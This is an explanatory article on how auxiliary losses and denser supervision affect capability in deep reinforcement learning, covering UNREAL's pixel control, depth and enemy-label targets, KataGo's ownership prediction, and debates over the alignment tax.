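# Auxiliary losses and denser supervision as sources of capability in deep reinforcement learning

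## The claim that more specification costs capability, and how added objectives test it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with a neural network, a function built from layers of adjustable numbers called weights. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) lists its early successes in games: superhuman Atari play from screen pixels, mastery of Go, and wins over top poker professionals.

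In the simplest form of deep reinforcement learning, the network learns from reward alone. Many agents also learn to predict what they will see next, earn bonuses for reaching unfamiliar places, or receive labels for intermediate steps. One view, which appears in several forms in AI research, is that the more a training process specifies, the less capable the resulting system will be. Specification here means everything the training signal conveys about what the system should predict, value or do. Comparing agents trained with and without extra objectives is a fairly direct way to test parts of this view.

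### Agents, rewards and the combined loss

Researchers call the learner an agent and call whatever it acts on the environment. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment moves from its current state to a new one and returns a reward, which is a number. In a video game the actions are joystick movements and the reward is usually the change in score. The agent often sees only part of the state, such as the current screen, and has to infer the rest from what it saw earlier.

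A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each situation. The return is the total reward from some moment onward, with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. The value function V(s) is the agent's expected return when it starts in state s and follows its policy. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

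Learning from reward is hard when the reward is sparse, meaning that it arrives rarely. A game of Go yields one result after a couple of hundred moves, and the network has to learn from that single number which moves and which features of the board mattered.

In most deep agents, the lower layers of the network, called the encoder, turn raw input into a shorter list of features, called the representation. Small output heads in the same network then use this representation, one to produce the policy and another to estimate the value. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) illustrates a good representation with the example of a self-driving car, which needs the positions and speeds of other vehicles but can ignore the colour of the buildings.

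Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures error. An agent with an extra objective reduces a combined loss:

L = L_RL + λ·L_aux

Training reduces the total loss L = L_RL + λL_aux. L_RL is the reinforcement-learning loss, computed from reward. In a typical agent, it combines the error in the value estimates with a term that makes an action more likely if it led to more return than expected. L_aux is the auxiliary loss, the error in predicting an extra target such as the next reward or the next screen. The researcher chooses the weight λ, which sets how much this error counts. At λ = 0 the agent learns from reward alone. When there are several extra targets, Echchahed and Castro give each its own weight and add the terms.

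What the extra term does is easiest to see in a single training step:

θ ← θ − α(∇L_RL + λ∇L_aux)

θ stands for the weights, α for the step size, and ∇ for the direction in which a loss rises fastest. The policy head has no part in computing an auxiliary prediction, so ∇L_aux leaves that head's own weights alone. It changes the encoder. Once training ends the researcher can throw the auxiliary head away, and what remains of the extra objective is its effect on the features (and, through the agent's changed behaviour along the way, on the experience it gathered).

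Other added objectives change the reward. An intrinsic reward is one the agent generates for itself, for instance when it reaches unfamiliar states, while reward shaping adds rewards for partial progress. In both cases the agent maximises r + βb, where r is the original reward, b is the bonus and β is the bonus's weight. Because the bonus affects the policy directly, a badly chosen one can lead the agent to collect bonuses instead of points.

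### Hints, multitask learning and Horde

The idea of an extra target is older than deep reinforcement learning. *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning*, a 2015 paper, credits Suddarth and Kergosien with proposing in 1990 that an auxiliary task could help train a neural network, which generalises better when several tasks share its hidden features. *Including Hints in Training Neural Nets* (1991) used the minimum Hamming distance between patterns (the number of positions in which two patterns differ) as its hint. It explains that hints speed up learning because they "reduce the solution space", an effect that also worries critics of specification.

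Rich Caruana developed the idea under the name multitask learning. Every learner needs some inductive bias, a set of assumptions that favours one generalisation over another when both fit the data. Researchers usually supplied it by writing human expertise into the program. Caruana (1993), in *Multitask Learning*, suggested that collecting additional teaching signal may often be more practical. A year later Caruana reported that networks trained on several related tasks at once generalised 10 to 40 percent better in two domains, road following and object recognition. He traced the gain to five mechanisms, all of which result from summing error gradients at the shared hidden layer, as in the training step above. One of them, data amplification, works like an increase in sample size because the extra targets add information about the same examples.

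These were supervised problems, with a correct answer for every example. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) took the step to reinforcement learning with *Horde*, a robot architecture for learning general knowledge from a stream of sensor readings. *Horde* consists of many small learners called demons. Each demon learns a value function that answers one question about the world, using its own policy and its own reward function, unrelated to the robot's base problem. A value function can therefore predict any signal the robot receives, not only the score. However, the demons were independent of one another, and the aim was to learn about the world. Later work used such predictions to shape the features of one deep network to help with one main task.

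### Three versions of the claim

The general claim that specifying more in training reduces capability seems to have no canonical statement. Different people have made narrower claims about different mechanisms, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

The capacity version starts from the fact that a network is finite. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) describes tasks "competing for the limited resources of a single learning system", and adds that many algorithms get distracted by whichever task has the densest or largest rewards. A little mathematics supports the worry. Let θ* be the weights that minimise L_RL alone, and let θ_λ be the weights that minimise the combined loss. Then

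L_RL(θ_λ) ≥ L_RL(θ*)

since θ* has the lowest possible L_RL by definition. The two sides are equal if some single set of weights minimises both terms at once, and a larger network has a better chance of containing such a set. On this reasoning the cost of an added objective should be worst in small networks and fade in large ones.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. The PopArt work rescaled each task's contribution so that all had a similar effect on learning, and one set of weights then exceeded median human performance across the whole set of tasks. The tasks there seem to have competed more because their contributions were unequal than because the network lacked capacity. Echchahed and Castro give a warning more relevant to auxiliary losses, that a representation with too much information can slow learning. A network that must reconstruct its whole input may preserve irrelevant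 detail when the parts that matter occupy only a small portion of the image.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) applies a similar capacity argument to safety training. In its toy model, each correction of a model's failures uses up "capability headroom", H = 1 − B/N, where N is the model's size and B is the accumulated burden of corrections. If the burden grows faster than the model, the headroom runs out. But Canale calls this a conceptual budget, not a count of parameters, and points out that corrections in real training do not lock weights in place. The toy model makes the worry precise, but its numbers are illustrative, so it is not evidence that the worry is correct.

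The bitter-lesson version of the claim is about human knowledge. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, by a large margin. By Sutton's account, researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built in their own understanding of the domain, and search or learning at greater scale overtook them. Sutton argues that building in knowledge always helps in the short term, but that in the long run it plateaus and even inhibits progress.

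Applied to auxiliary losses, Sutton's argument predicts nearly the opposite of the capacity version: a hand-designed target should help at first and then hinder learning as computation grows. An early gain from such a target is therefore consistent with his argument, and only a gain that persists at large scale would be evidence against it. Sutton also argues that encoding knowledge takes researchers' time away from scaling, an effect that no single experiment can measure.

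The essay opposes building in the contents of human thought, such as ideas about space, objects or symmetries, but it does not oppose extra targets as such. Sutton is also the first author of the Horde paper, which gave a robot many learning targets. Auxiliary losses vary in how much human thought they build in, from very little when the target is the next screen to a good deal when it is a chess player's notion of king safety. The bitter-lesson version of the claim applies most strongly to the losses that build in the most.

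The constraint version of the claim concerns requirements that rule something out. In the literature on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, it is usually called the alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and described a possible tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is competent. Some later papers treat the tension as certain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the phenomenon that fine-tuning on safety data will "inevitably sacrifice model general performance". *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) instead defines it as the score on a general evaluation before safety training minus the score afterwards. This difference can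 be zero or negative, so the definition does not assume that safety training reduces performance.

Others doubt that this loss of capability is necessary. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, reports that alignment researchers have historically predicted a significant tax and argues that this looks increasingly unlikely. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats the evidence as a reason to measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume an unavoidable loss. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike separates three kinds of tax: lost performance, the effort and expense of aligning a model, and the time it takes to get the model ready for release. Only lost performance is a loss of capability in the sense used here.

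### The subset argument

The constraint version has a formal core that is hard to dispute. Let Π be the set of all policies open to an agent, let J(π) be the expected score of policy π on the main objective, the reward or score on which people finally judge the agent, and let C be the subset of policies that satisfy some requirement. Then

max J(π) over C ≤ max J(π) over Π

because every policy in C is also in Π, so the best of C was already available. Suppose three policies score 10, 8 and 5. A rule against the first lowers the best available score to 8. A rule against the third costs nothing. In general the two sides are equal exactly when at least one of the best policies satisfies the requirement, so the argument shows that a constraint cannot raise the ceiling. It does not show that the ceiling falls.

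*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a nearly pure case of the trade-off between specification and capability. A language model writes several responses to a prompt, and a rule selects the one with the highest r − λc, where r scores helpfulness, c scores harmfulness and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For a fixed set of responses, no choice of λ can beat λ = 0 on helpfulness. In the experiments, values of λ below a certain threshold broke the limit on harm, while values above it met the limit but gave up more helpfulness than necessary. At the threshold, the loss of helpfulness was as small as the limit allowed.

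In that example, we only choose among finished candidates, without training any. Training is a search that seldom finds the best policy in the set. The inequality applies to the best policies that exist, but a benchmark compares the policies that two training runs found, and a run with more guidance may find a better one.

### What the extra specification is, and what capability means

An extra requirement can be an added signal, which is there only to help the agent learn, or a behavioural constraint, which rules out some behaviour that the main objective would allow. The test is whether an agent that earns a perfect score on the main objective but completely ignores the requirement has failed in some way. If so, the requirement is a constraint; otherwise it is an added signal. Next-screen prediction is an added signal, because an agent that wins every game but predicts screens badly is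 still a success. A ban on harmful answers is a constraint.

The subset argument does not apply to an added signal, because the signal does not rule out any policy. For the same reason, added signals cannot refute the inequality for constraints, however many of them turn out to help. Their success is evidence against the capacity version, against the bitter-lesson version if the gains last at scale, and against the sweeping claim that any extra specification must reduce capability.

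Capability also needs to be divided into sample efficiency, which is how little experience an agent needs to reach a given score, and final performance, which is its score at the end of training. If one agent reaches 500 points after a million steps and another needs four million, and both finish at 800, then the first is four times as sample-efficient at 500 points, but their final performance is the same. Learning curves can also cross, so that the agent that led early finishes behind, as one would expect from Sutton's argument.

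Learning speed and final performance are not fully separate measures. Experiments stop when the budget runs out, often while the learning curves are still rising, and a "final" score taken then partly measures speed. A claim about final performance is much stronger if both curves have flattened.

### What a good counterexample needs

A high score from an agent with an auxiliary loss is weak evidence by itself that the loss helped, since the agent may differ in many other ways from the agents it is compared with. The basic test is an ablation, which removes one component and leaves the rest unchanged. This means setting λ to zero for an auxiliary loss, or β to zero for a bonus, and training again.

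The two agents should then have equal data and equal compute. An auxiliary head adds parameters and computation, so a gain could come from a larger network or more processing per step of experience. Data is harder to equalize when the extra target is a privileged label, one taken from information the agent will not have when it acts, because both agents may play the same number of games while one learns more from each. That extra learning is the advantage under test, but it depends on labels that are hard to obtain in some settings.

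Baselines need tuning too. Echchahed and Castro list the choice of λ among the drawbacks of auxiliary tasks because it requires a search over settings. If a team tries twenty values of λ but runs the plain agent only once, on default settings, the auxiliary method gets nineteen more chances to score well.

Chance also complicates comparisons between agents. The random seed sets the network's starting weights and the random choices made during training. In reinforcement learning, small early differences compound because the agent's behaviour determines the data it learns from next, so two runs of the same algorithm can end with very different scores. A comparison therefore needs several seeds for each agent and should report the spread alongside the average.

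The evaluation must also measure performance on the main objective. Predicting the next observation well shows only that an agent has learned the auxiliary task. If the agent receives bonus rewards, the evaluation must exclude them from its score.

One sound counterexample refutes the claim that more specification always reduces capability. Refuting the claim that it usually does so takes a fair sample of cases, which published papers don't provide because researchers tend to write up the auxiliary losses that worked. Failures and null results therefore deserve extra weight. Testing the bitter-lesson version also requires repeating the same comparison at several scales of computation, to see whether the gap between the two agents holds, closes or changes sign.

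## UNREAL: auxiliary control and reward prediction in 3D mazes and Atari

UNREAL is a game-playing agent that learns hundreds of extra targets alongside its main task. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) reported that these targets made the agent learn about ten times faster in 3D mazes and finish with higher scores. A simpler target, reconstructing the input image, lowered final scores. Both experiments used the same base agent and the same kind of maze, which makes it easier to study why some targets help and others do not.

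UNREAL's extra value functions resemble the demons of Horde, which had separate weights. But UNREAL's value functions share an encoder with the policy, so learning them changes the features the agent uses to act.

### The base agent

UNREAL extends A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a leading agent of the time. The actor is the agent's policy head, and the critic is its value head. The input, an 84 × 84 pixel colour image, passes through two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across it, and then a layer of 256 units. An LSTM, a layer whose memory carries over from one step to the next, combines the result with the agent's last action and reward. Memory helps in a first-person game because the agent can't see most of the maze at any moment.

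Every 20 steps the agent computes a return from the rewards it actually received, plus the critic's estimate of everything after that:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ¹⁹r₁₉ + γ²⁰V(s₂₀)

The update makes an action more likely if G is higher than V(s₀), and it moves the critic's estimate towards G. A small entropy bonus rewards the policy for staying somewhat random, so it does not settle on one action too soon. Many copies of the agent play at once and update the same weights.

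A3C learns from each stretch of experience once and then discards it. UNREAL also stores the latest 2,000 steps of experience in a replay buffer and trains its auxiliary losses on samples from it.

### Pixel control, reward prediction and value replay

For pixel control, the agent divides the central 80 × 80 pixels of the picture into a 20 × 20 grid of cells. Each cell's reward is the average amount by which its pixels changed since the previous frame. For each cell, the network learns Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts to change that cell as much as possible. With the 17 actions available in the mazes, the network outputs 400 × 17 = 6,800 Q-values per step.

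The training method is Q-learning, which reduces the squared difference between a Q-value and a better-informed estimate of the same quantity:

(d₀ + γd₁ + … + γⁿ max Q(sₙ, a) − Q(s₀, a₀))²

Here d is the change in the cell at each step, and the maximum runs over the actions available n steps later. Q-learning can estimate the value of one policy from experience gathered by another. The agent can therefore learn all 400 sets of Q-values while it plays for points, without ever acting on any of them.

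Jaderberg and colleagues chose pixel changes because large changes in the picture often correspond to important events. They illustrate control with a baby that wants to see as much red as possible. To predict how much red it can see, the baby has to understand that it can pick up a red object, move towards one, or cry until its parents bring one. These skills are useful for many other goals, but the baby would not need them just to reconstruct the redness of an image.

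Reward prediction is a simpler task in which the network takes three consecutive frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Rewards are rare, however. If one frame in a hundred brings a reward, a predictor that always outputs "zero" is right 99 percent of the time without learning anything useful. UNREAL therefore splits its replay buffer into rewarding and unrewarding sequences and samples equally from both. Training the critic on this sample would distort its value estimates, but using it for reward prediction doesn't harm the values or the policy, because the agent uses the reward predictor only to shape features.

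Value replay gives the critic more training on its existing target by reusing stored sequences. The window for computing the return starts at random positions.

The full loss adds these terms to the A3C loss:

L = L_A3C + λ_VR·L_VR + λ_PC·ΣL_Q + λ_RP·L_RP

L_VR is the value replay loss, ΣL_Q is the pixel control loss summed over all cells, and L_RP is the reward prediction loss. The weights λ_VR and λ_RP were both 1. Each run used a random λ_PC, between 0.01 and 0.1 in the mazes and between 0.0001 and 0.01 in Atari, where games differ widely in how much their pixels change. All the terms use only information that plain A3C also receives.

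### Results in Labyrinth and Atari

The main tests used Labyrinth, a first-person 3D platform based on the shooter Quake III. Jaderberg and colleagues used 13 levels. In two of them the agent gathers fruit, and in six it looks for a goal in a maze with a fixed layout. Three levels generate a new maze for every episode, and the last two are laser-tag games against scripted opponents.

To compare levels with different scoring, they used the human-normalised score:

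100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play scores 0 percent on this scale and an expert human scores 100 percent. UNREAL raised the mean across the 13 levels from 54 to 87 percent. Each of the three additions improved on plain A3C by itself, and combining them improved scores further. The paper's text describes the mean as more than doubling, but it rose only about 1.6 times. The median did slightly more than double, from 45 to 92 percent, so the text may give the median's increase as the mean's.

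The gain in speed was larger. UNREAL reached A3C's best score in a tenth of the steps on average (the median speed-up was 11×), and it was 18 times faster on one level with a moving goal. A3C never learned on one of the fruit levels, so no speed-up could be measured there.

These results are evidence against the capacity version of the claim, at least in its simple form. The network was small, with two convolutional layers and 256 memory cells, and it had to support 400 extra sets of Q-values. If the capacity version were right, performance on the main task should have suffered most in this situation, but final scores rose.

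On 57 Atari games, UNREAL reached a mean score of 880 percent and a median of 250 percent, ahead of the best earlier agents. The median better reflects a typical game, because a few very high scores can greatly raise the mean.

Jaderberg and colleagues also tested how sensitive the agents were to the learning rate and entropy bonus. They ran each Atari game with 50 random choices of these settings and sorted the final scores from best to worst. An agent that needs careful tuning would show a few high scores and then a steep drop. UNREAL was substantially more robust than A3C, and in Labyrinth every auxiliary task contributed to this robustness.

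### Why reconstructing the picture lowered final scores

On three maze levels, Jaderberg and colleagues compared pixel control with two simpler losses, one for reconstructing the input image and one for predicting the immediate change in its pixels. They retuned the learning rate and the weight of the auxiliary loss for each method on each level, and plotted the five best settings.

Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than A3C with no auxiliary loss. Predicting pixel changes did better than reconstruction, and controlling those changes did best. In a preliminary test on one level, an agent that learned to control its own internal features instead of pixels also outperformed plain A3C.

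They hypothesize that reconstruction puts too much weight on irrelevant parts of the picture, while the objects that bring reward are rarely visible. A typical reconstruction loss adds up the error over all pixels, and an apple covering 10 × 10 pixels would take up only about 1.4 percent of an 84 × 84 picture. The rest is mostly walls, floor and sky, and in Labyrinth the wall and floor textures often move, which makes them harder to reproduce. The network can therefore reduce its loss much more by learning to reproduce textures than by learning to reproduce apples.

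The hypothesis also fits the crossing learning curves. Early in training the agent has met few rewards, so any signal that trains the encoder to represent edges and surfaces is useful. Later the agent needs features for finding goals, but the reconstruction loss keeps training the encoder to represent textures. Predicting changes at least ignores whatever stays still. Pixel control goes further by also requiring the network to learn what its actions will do over several steps.

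However, Jaderberg and colleagues did not test the hypothesis directly. They could have repeated the comparison with a larger encoder, or reduced the weight of the background in the reconstruction loss. It is also unclear why tuning the auxiliary weight did not prevent the harm. With a weight close to zero, the reconstruction agent would have been almost the same as plain A3C, so a search that included very small weights should have found settings that did little harm. The search may not have gone low enough, or a weight large enough to help early may have been too large later on.

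More recent work supports the idea that the content of the target matters. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) tested auxiliary losses in a planning system for object-handling tasks. In a stacking task, a model that learned to predict only the hand's position did better on trials where the object barely had to move, but significantly worse where the object had to travel more than 13 centimetres. A model that learned only the object's position did better where the object had to move 4 to 13 centimetres and worse where it barely had to move. Models that learned both positions improved on the short movements and did not get worse on the long ones.

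Capacity alone doesn't easily explain that last result. If the hand target did damage by using up network capacity, adding the object target should have made things worse, but it removed the damage. The problem seems to have been that a single target biased the features towards one part of the task.

Reconstruction does not always hurt performance. The later agent DreamerV3 uses it as its main learning signal, and the 2025 survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* includes it among the auxiliary methods proposed for agents that learn from images. The UNREAL result is best read as a finding about one loss in visually busy mazes with small, rare rewards.

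### How much came from replay and from selecting the best runs

UNREAL adds training targets to A3C, but it also replays stored experience for extra updates, whereas A3C uses each step once. The tenfold speed-up is measured in game steps and excludes the extra computation. Value replay alone also raised scores. Because it adds no new target, that part of the gain is evidence for reusing data and doesn't show that extra targets help.

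Extra updates cannot be the whole explanation, because the reconstruction loss also supplied extra gradients and the agent finished worse. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* provides a cleaner test of pixel control by itself. It used IMPALA, an agent in which many copies play and send their experience through a queue to a central learner. The agent trained on 30 levels of DeepMind Lab, the public version of Labyrinth, and learned from experience as it arrived instead of drawing on a replay buffer. With pixel control, it needed about 2 billion frames to match the score it reached without pixel control after 10 billion. The extra head added very little computation.

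*Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan, 2019) reports scores on the same 30 levels after 10 billion steps. The agent without pixel control averaged 73.5 percent of human performance, with each level capped at 100 percent. An agent with pixel control averaged 77.6 percent. Adding a large replay buffer raised this to 79.6 percent, and sharing the buffer among several agents raised it to 81.7 percent. The agents also differ in some other details, so these gains are only rough estimates of what each component contributed.

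Together, the two papers suggest that pixel control mainly improves sample efficiency. Its advantage after 10 billion steps was about four points, much less than its fivefold saving in data might suggest. But some advantage remained, which is some evidence against the bitter-lesson version, although that version hardly applies to pixel control because it builds in so little human knowledge.

How Jaderberg and colleagues averaged their runs is another reason for caution. The headline scores are the mean of the three best runs at each point in training, and the speed-ups use the best five. The best three can change during training, so the curve does not follow a fixed set of runs. Both agents benefited from this selection, but an agent whose scores vary more benefits more. UNREAL's runs also varied in one additional setting, λ_PC. The sorted scores of all runs partly address this concern, because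 they include the bad runs and UNREAL still looks better.

### Depth, loop closure and enemy labels

UNREAL's targets come from what the agent sees and the rewards it receives. In the same year, two other groups took targets from the game's internal data.

Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, trained an agent to find goals in five mazes. Their main auxiliary loss trained the agent to predict depth from the colour image, on a coarse map of 4 × 16 points with eight distance bands. A second loss, loop closure, trained it to predict whether it had returned to a place it visited earlier in the episode. The program computed the loop-closure labels by adding up the agent's velocity over time. It counted a return only if the agent had moved some distance away in between, to avoid trivial positives.

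They tried predicting depth from the convolutional layers and from the LSTM. The scores below are averages over the best five of 64 runs:

| Maze | Plain recurrent A3C | Depth from the LSTM | Depth from both places, plus loop closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-maze | 244 | 268 | 258 |
| Small, fixed goal | 98 | 119 | 116 |
| Large, fixed goal | 153 | 200 | 192 |
| Small, moving goal | 65 | 96 | 81 |
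| Large, moving goal | 57 | 103 | 91 |

In the two mazes with fixed goals, the agent that predicted depth from the LSTM reached 125 and 116 percent of an expert human's score. With moving goals it reached 91 percent in the small maze and 59 percent in the large one.

The plain agent in the table also has a simpler memory and fewer inputs. A closer comparison uses the same network with and without depth prediction, and measures the area under the learning curve, which reflects both learning speed and final score. Depth prediction multiplied that area by 1.4 to 2.6, depending on the maze. However, the version without depth prediction trained on clipped rewards, so an apple worth 1 point counted the same as a goal worth 10. Mirowski and colleagues clipped the rewards because learning was unstable otherwise. The depth loss made training stable enough to use the true rewards, so some of its benefit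 may have come from using them.

The agent with all the losses scored below the agent with a single depth loss in every maze. UNREAL-style reward prediction helped in four of the five mazes but reduced the area under the curve in the I-maze, and it added little when combined with depth prediction.

Another of their experiments gives a clue to why predicting depth helps. The agent did worse when it received depth as an input than when it had to predict it. The input gave the agent more information when it acted, so the benefit of prediction must have come from its effect on learning.

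Mirowski and colleagues also checked whether the depth loss helped only by giving the agent more updates. They trained the plain recurrent agent for twice as many frames in the large maze with a moving goal, and its score rose from 57 to 90. The depth agent scored 103 with the original number of frames and 114 with twice as many. The plain agent was still improving when the main experiment stopped, so part of the gap in the table's last row is a difference in learning speed. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the depth loss, because the two agents also had different networks and inputs.

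*Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lample and Chaplot, 2016) used a much simpler label. Its agent played deathmatches in the shooter game Doom, where the aim is to kill as many opponents as possible. At first the agent fired constantly, so that it would hit any enemy who walked into the line of fire. A small penalty for using ammunition did not change this, and a large penalty stopped the agent from firing at all.

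Lample and Chaplot suspected that the agent could not recognise enemies. They modified the game to report whether an enemy was visible in each frame, and trained the convolutional layers to predict this label alongside the Q-values. The label was available only during training. Within a few hours, the network detected enemies with 90 percent accuracy. After 65 hours, the agent's best ratio of kills to deaths was above 4.0, compared with less than 2.0 for the agent trained without the label.

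Both agents used replay, so replay cannot explain the difference. Lample and Chaplot also tried a separate network that predicted the enemy label and passed its prediction to the agent as an input, but this did no better than the original agent. As with depth, the label helped when learning to predict it shaped the features used for acting. The evidence is weaker than for the mazes because the comparison uses the best scores along two training curves and gives no spread over repeated runs. The agent also relied on reward shaping, with small rewards for picking up items and penalties for losing health.

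The enemy label builds in more human knowledge than pixel control does, because someone had to decide that the agent was failing to see enemies. If Sutton is right, the label's advantage should shrink as computation grows. Neither group repeated its comparison at several scales, so their results don't show whether it does.

### Pixel control in later agents

Pixel control remained in use for several years in first-person 3D games. *V-MPO* (2019), which introduced a method for training policies, used it as an auxiliary loss in DeepMind Lab. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) kept both pixel control and reward prediction in an agent that won more often than strong human players at Capture the Flag. An UNREAL agent trained on the same game with a reward only for winning or losing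 learned nothing. An auxiliary loss can improve the features, but the agent still needs enough reward to learn how to use them.

Later agents also replaced pixel control. In *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Avila Pires and colleagues (2020) trained their agent to predict learned summaries of future observations instead of pixel changes. Over 16 runs on the 30 DeepMind Lab levels, this beat pixel control throughout training. They suggest that losses computed on pixels can miss small details that matter for the task, which is close to the explanation for the reconstruction result in UNREAL. But a method that predicted future frames with a strong image model also did slightly better than pixel control, so a pixel-based target is not necessarily poor. In *Lucy-SKG*, Moschopoulos, Lazaridis and colleagues (2023) kept UNREAL's reward prediction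 for an agent that plays the car-football game Rocket League. Because the agent's input is a list of objects rather than pixels, pixel control doesn't apply, and they paired reward prediction with a task of representing the game state.

The benefit is less clear in Atari. When Guo and colleagues trained a single agent on all 57 games, auxiliary losses, including pixel control, gave at most minimal improvements. They point out that nearly everything the agent needs to know is visible on an Atari screen, while most of it is out of view in a maze. They also reused nearly all their settings from DeepMind Lab, which may have put the auxiliary losses at a disadvantage. UNREAL's Atari scores came from agents trained on one game at a time, with replay and reward prediction as well as pixel control, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that pixel control may have contributed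 only a small part of UNREAL's gain in Atari.

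## KataGo: predicting who owns each point of the Go board

Most of the extra targets in the maze and shooter experiments described what the agent saw. KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, adds targets that describe parts of the final result. It learns to predict which player will own each point of the board and the winning margin. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2020) removed the program's main components one at a time, and removing these targets slowed learning the most.

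### Search results and one label per game

KataGo follows the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, which starts from random play and learns only from games against itself. Its network has a policy head, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value head, which estimates who will win. Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a series of playouts that explore possible continuations. At every step down the tree, a playout takes the move c with the highest value of

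V(c) + k·P(c)·√ΣN / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average predicted result of the positions already explored beyond that move, and P(c) is the probability the policy head gives the move. N(c) is the number of earlier playouts through the move, ΣN is the total over all moves from the same position, and k is a constant. The second term is large for moves that have a high probability from the policy head but that the search has rarely tried. When a playout reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages for the moves that led there.

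After several hundred playouts, the share that went through each move forms a new probability distribution, π. It is usually better than the policy head's first guess because the search has looked ahead. Training moves the policy head towards π and the value head towards the actual result:

L = −1.5 Σ z log ẑ − Σ π log π̂ + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result (win or loss), ẑ is the predicted probability of each result, and π̂ is the output of the policy head. The last term keeps the weights small.

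The policy head learns from much more information than the value head. In the AlphaZero baseline of *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026), the policy head gets a new target at every position, but all positions in a game share one value target, the final outcome. KataGo's main run recorded 241 million positions from 4.2 million games, or about 57 policy targets for every result.

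The result is also noisy. Suppose Black has a 60 percent chance of winning from some position. The label will be "loss" in four games out of ten on average, even if the network's estimate is exactly right. The average result of n independent games has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), so it takes about 96 games to reduce that error to 5 percentage points. The same middle-game position will almost never come up 96 times. The network therefore has to pool results from similar positions and learn which positions are similar from the same noisy labels.

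### The added targets and their weights

Under the rules KataGo trains on, each point of the board that a player occupies or surrounds at the end scores 1. White, who moves second, also receives a bonus called komi, typically 7.5. A full board has 19 × 19 = 361 points, and Black wins if

(Black's points) − (White's points) − 7.5 > 0

AlphaZero learns only whether this sum is positive. Wu added the sum itself and the individual points as targets. The ownership loss is

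L_own = −(1.5/b²) Σ o(l, p) log ô(l, p)

where b is the width of the board and the sum runs over every point l and both players p. The label o is 1 if the player owns the point at the end, 0 if not, and 0.5 if the players share it. Dividing by b² turns the sum into an average over the board, so ownership as a whole has the same nominal weight, 1.5, as the game result.

For the score, the network outputs a probability p̂(x) for every possible final margin x, and two losses compare it with the actual margin:

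L_pdf = −0.02 Σ p(x) log p̂(x)

L_cdf = 0.02 Σₓ (Σ_{y<x} [p(y) − p̂(y)])²

The first loss rewards the network for putting probability on the exact margin, and the second rewards it for being close. Suppose Black wins by 3.5 points. If the network had put all its probability on 5.5, the second loss would be 0.04, and if it had put it all on 40.5, the second loss would be 0.74. The first loss would be the same for both forecasts.

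The last addition is a prediction of the opponent's next move:

L_opp = −0.15 Σ π_opp(m) log π̂_opp(m)

The target for predicting the opponent's reply, π_opp, is the search distribution from the following turn. KataGo never uses this prediction to play. Wu added it for regularisation, to discourage the network from fitting chance patterns in a limited set of games.

These labels don't require a human expert, because KataGo can compute them from its own games. It has to play those games to the end, whereas AlphaZero resigns when it is clearly losing. To limit the extra computation, KataGo searches less once one side's position looks hopeless, and it records fewer of those positions for training.

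Wu mostly guessed the weights of the auxiliary losses, aiming for gradients between 10 and 40 percent as large as those of the main heads. Wu lacked the resources to tune these weights carefully, so extra tuning cannot explain the advantage of the auxiliary losses.

### A game lost in one corner

To explain why ownership labels help, Wu gives the example of a game that the network lost mainly because it misjudged one region.

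Halfway through a game, the network predicts that Black will finish with 190 points to White's 171 and win by 11.5. It gives Black an 80 percent chance of winning. Black's predicted total includes a 25-point corner, which the network assigns to Black with 90 percent confidence. But Black's stones there are weaker than they look, and White captures them, while the rest of the board ends as predicted. Black finishes with 165 points to White's 196 and loses by 38.5.

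With only the game result, the network learns that it gave an 80 percent chance to a Black win that did not happen. The gradient from this error passes back through every feature that made Black look good, including those that correctly evaluated the other three corners and the centre. The label doesn't show which evaluation was wrong, so the network can learn this only by comparing many games, in some of which Black held a similar corner and in others lost it. Working out which part of a decision or judgement caused the outcome is called the credit assignment problem.

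With ownership labels, each of the 25 corner points produces a large error, because the network gave White only a 10 percent chance of owning it. If the network gave the right owner a 95 percent chance at each of the other 336 points, those errors are small. The corner covers 7 percent of the board but accounts for about 77 percent of the ownership loss:

| | Points | Loss per point | Total before weighting |
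|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged corner | 25 | −ln 0.10 ≈ 2.30 | 57.6 |
| Rest of the board | 336 | −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 | 17.2 |

Most of the correction therefore goes to the features that described the corner.

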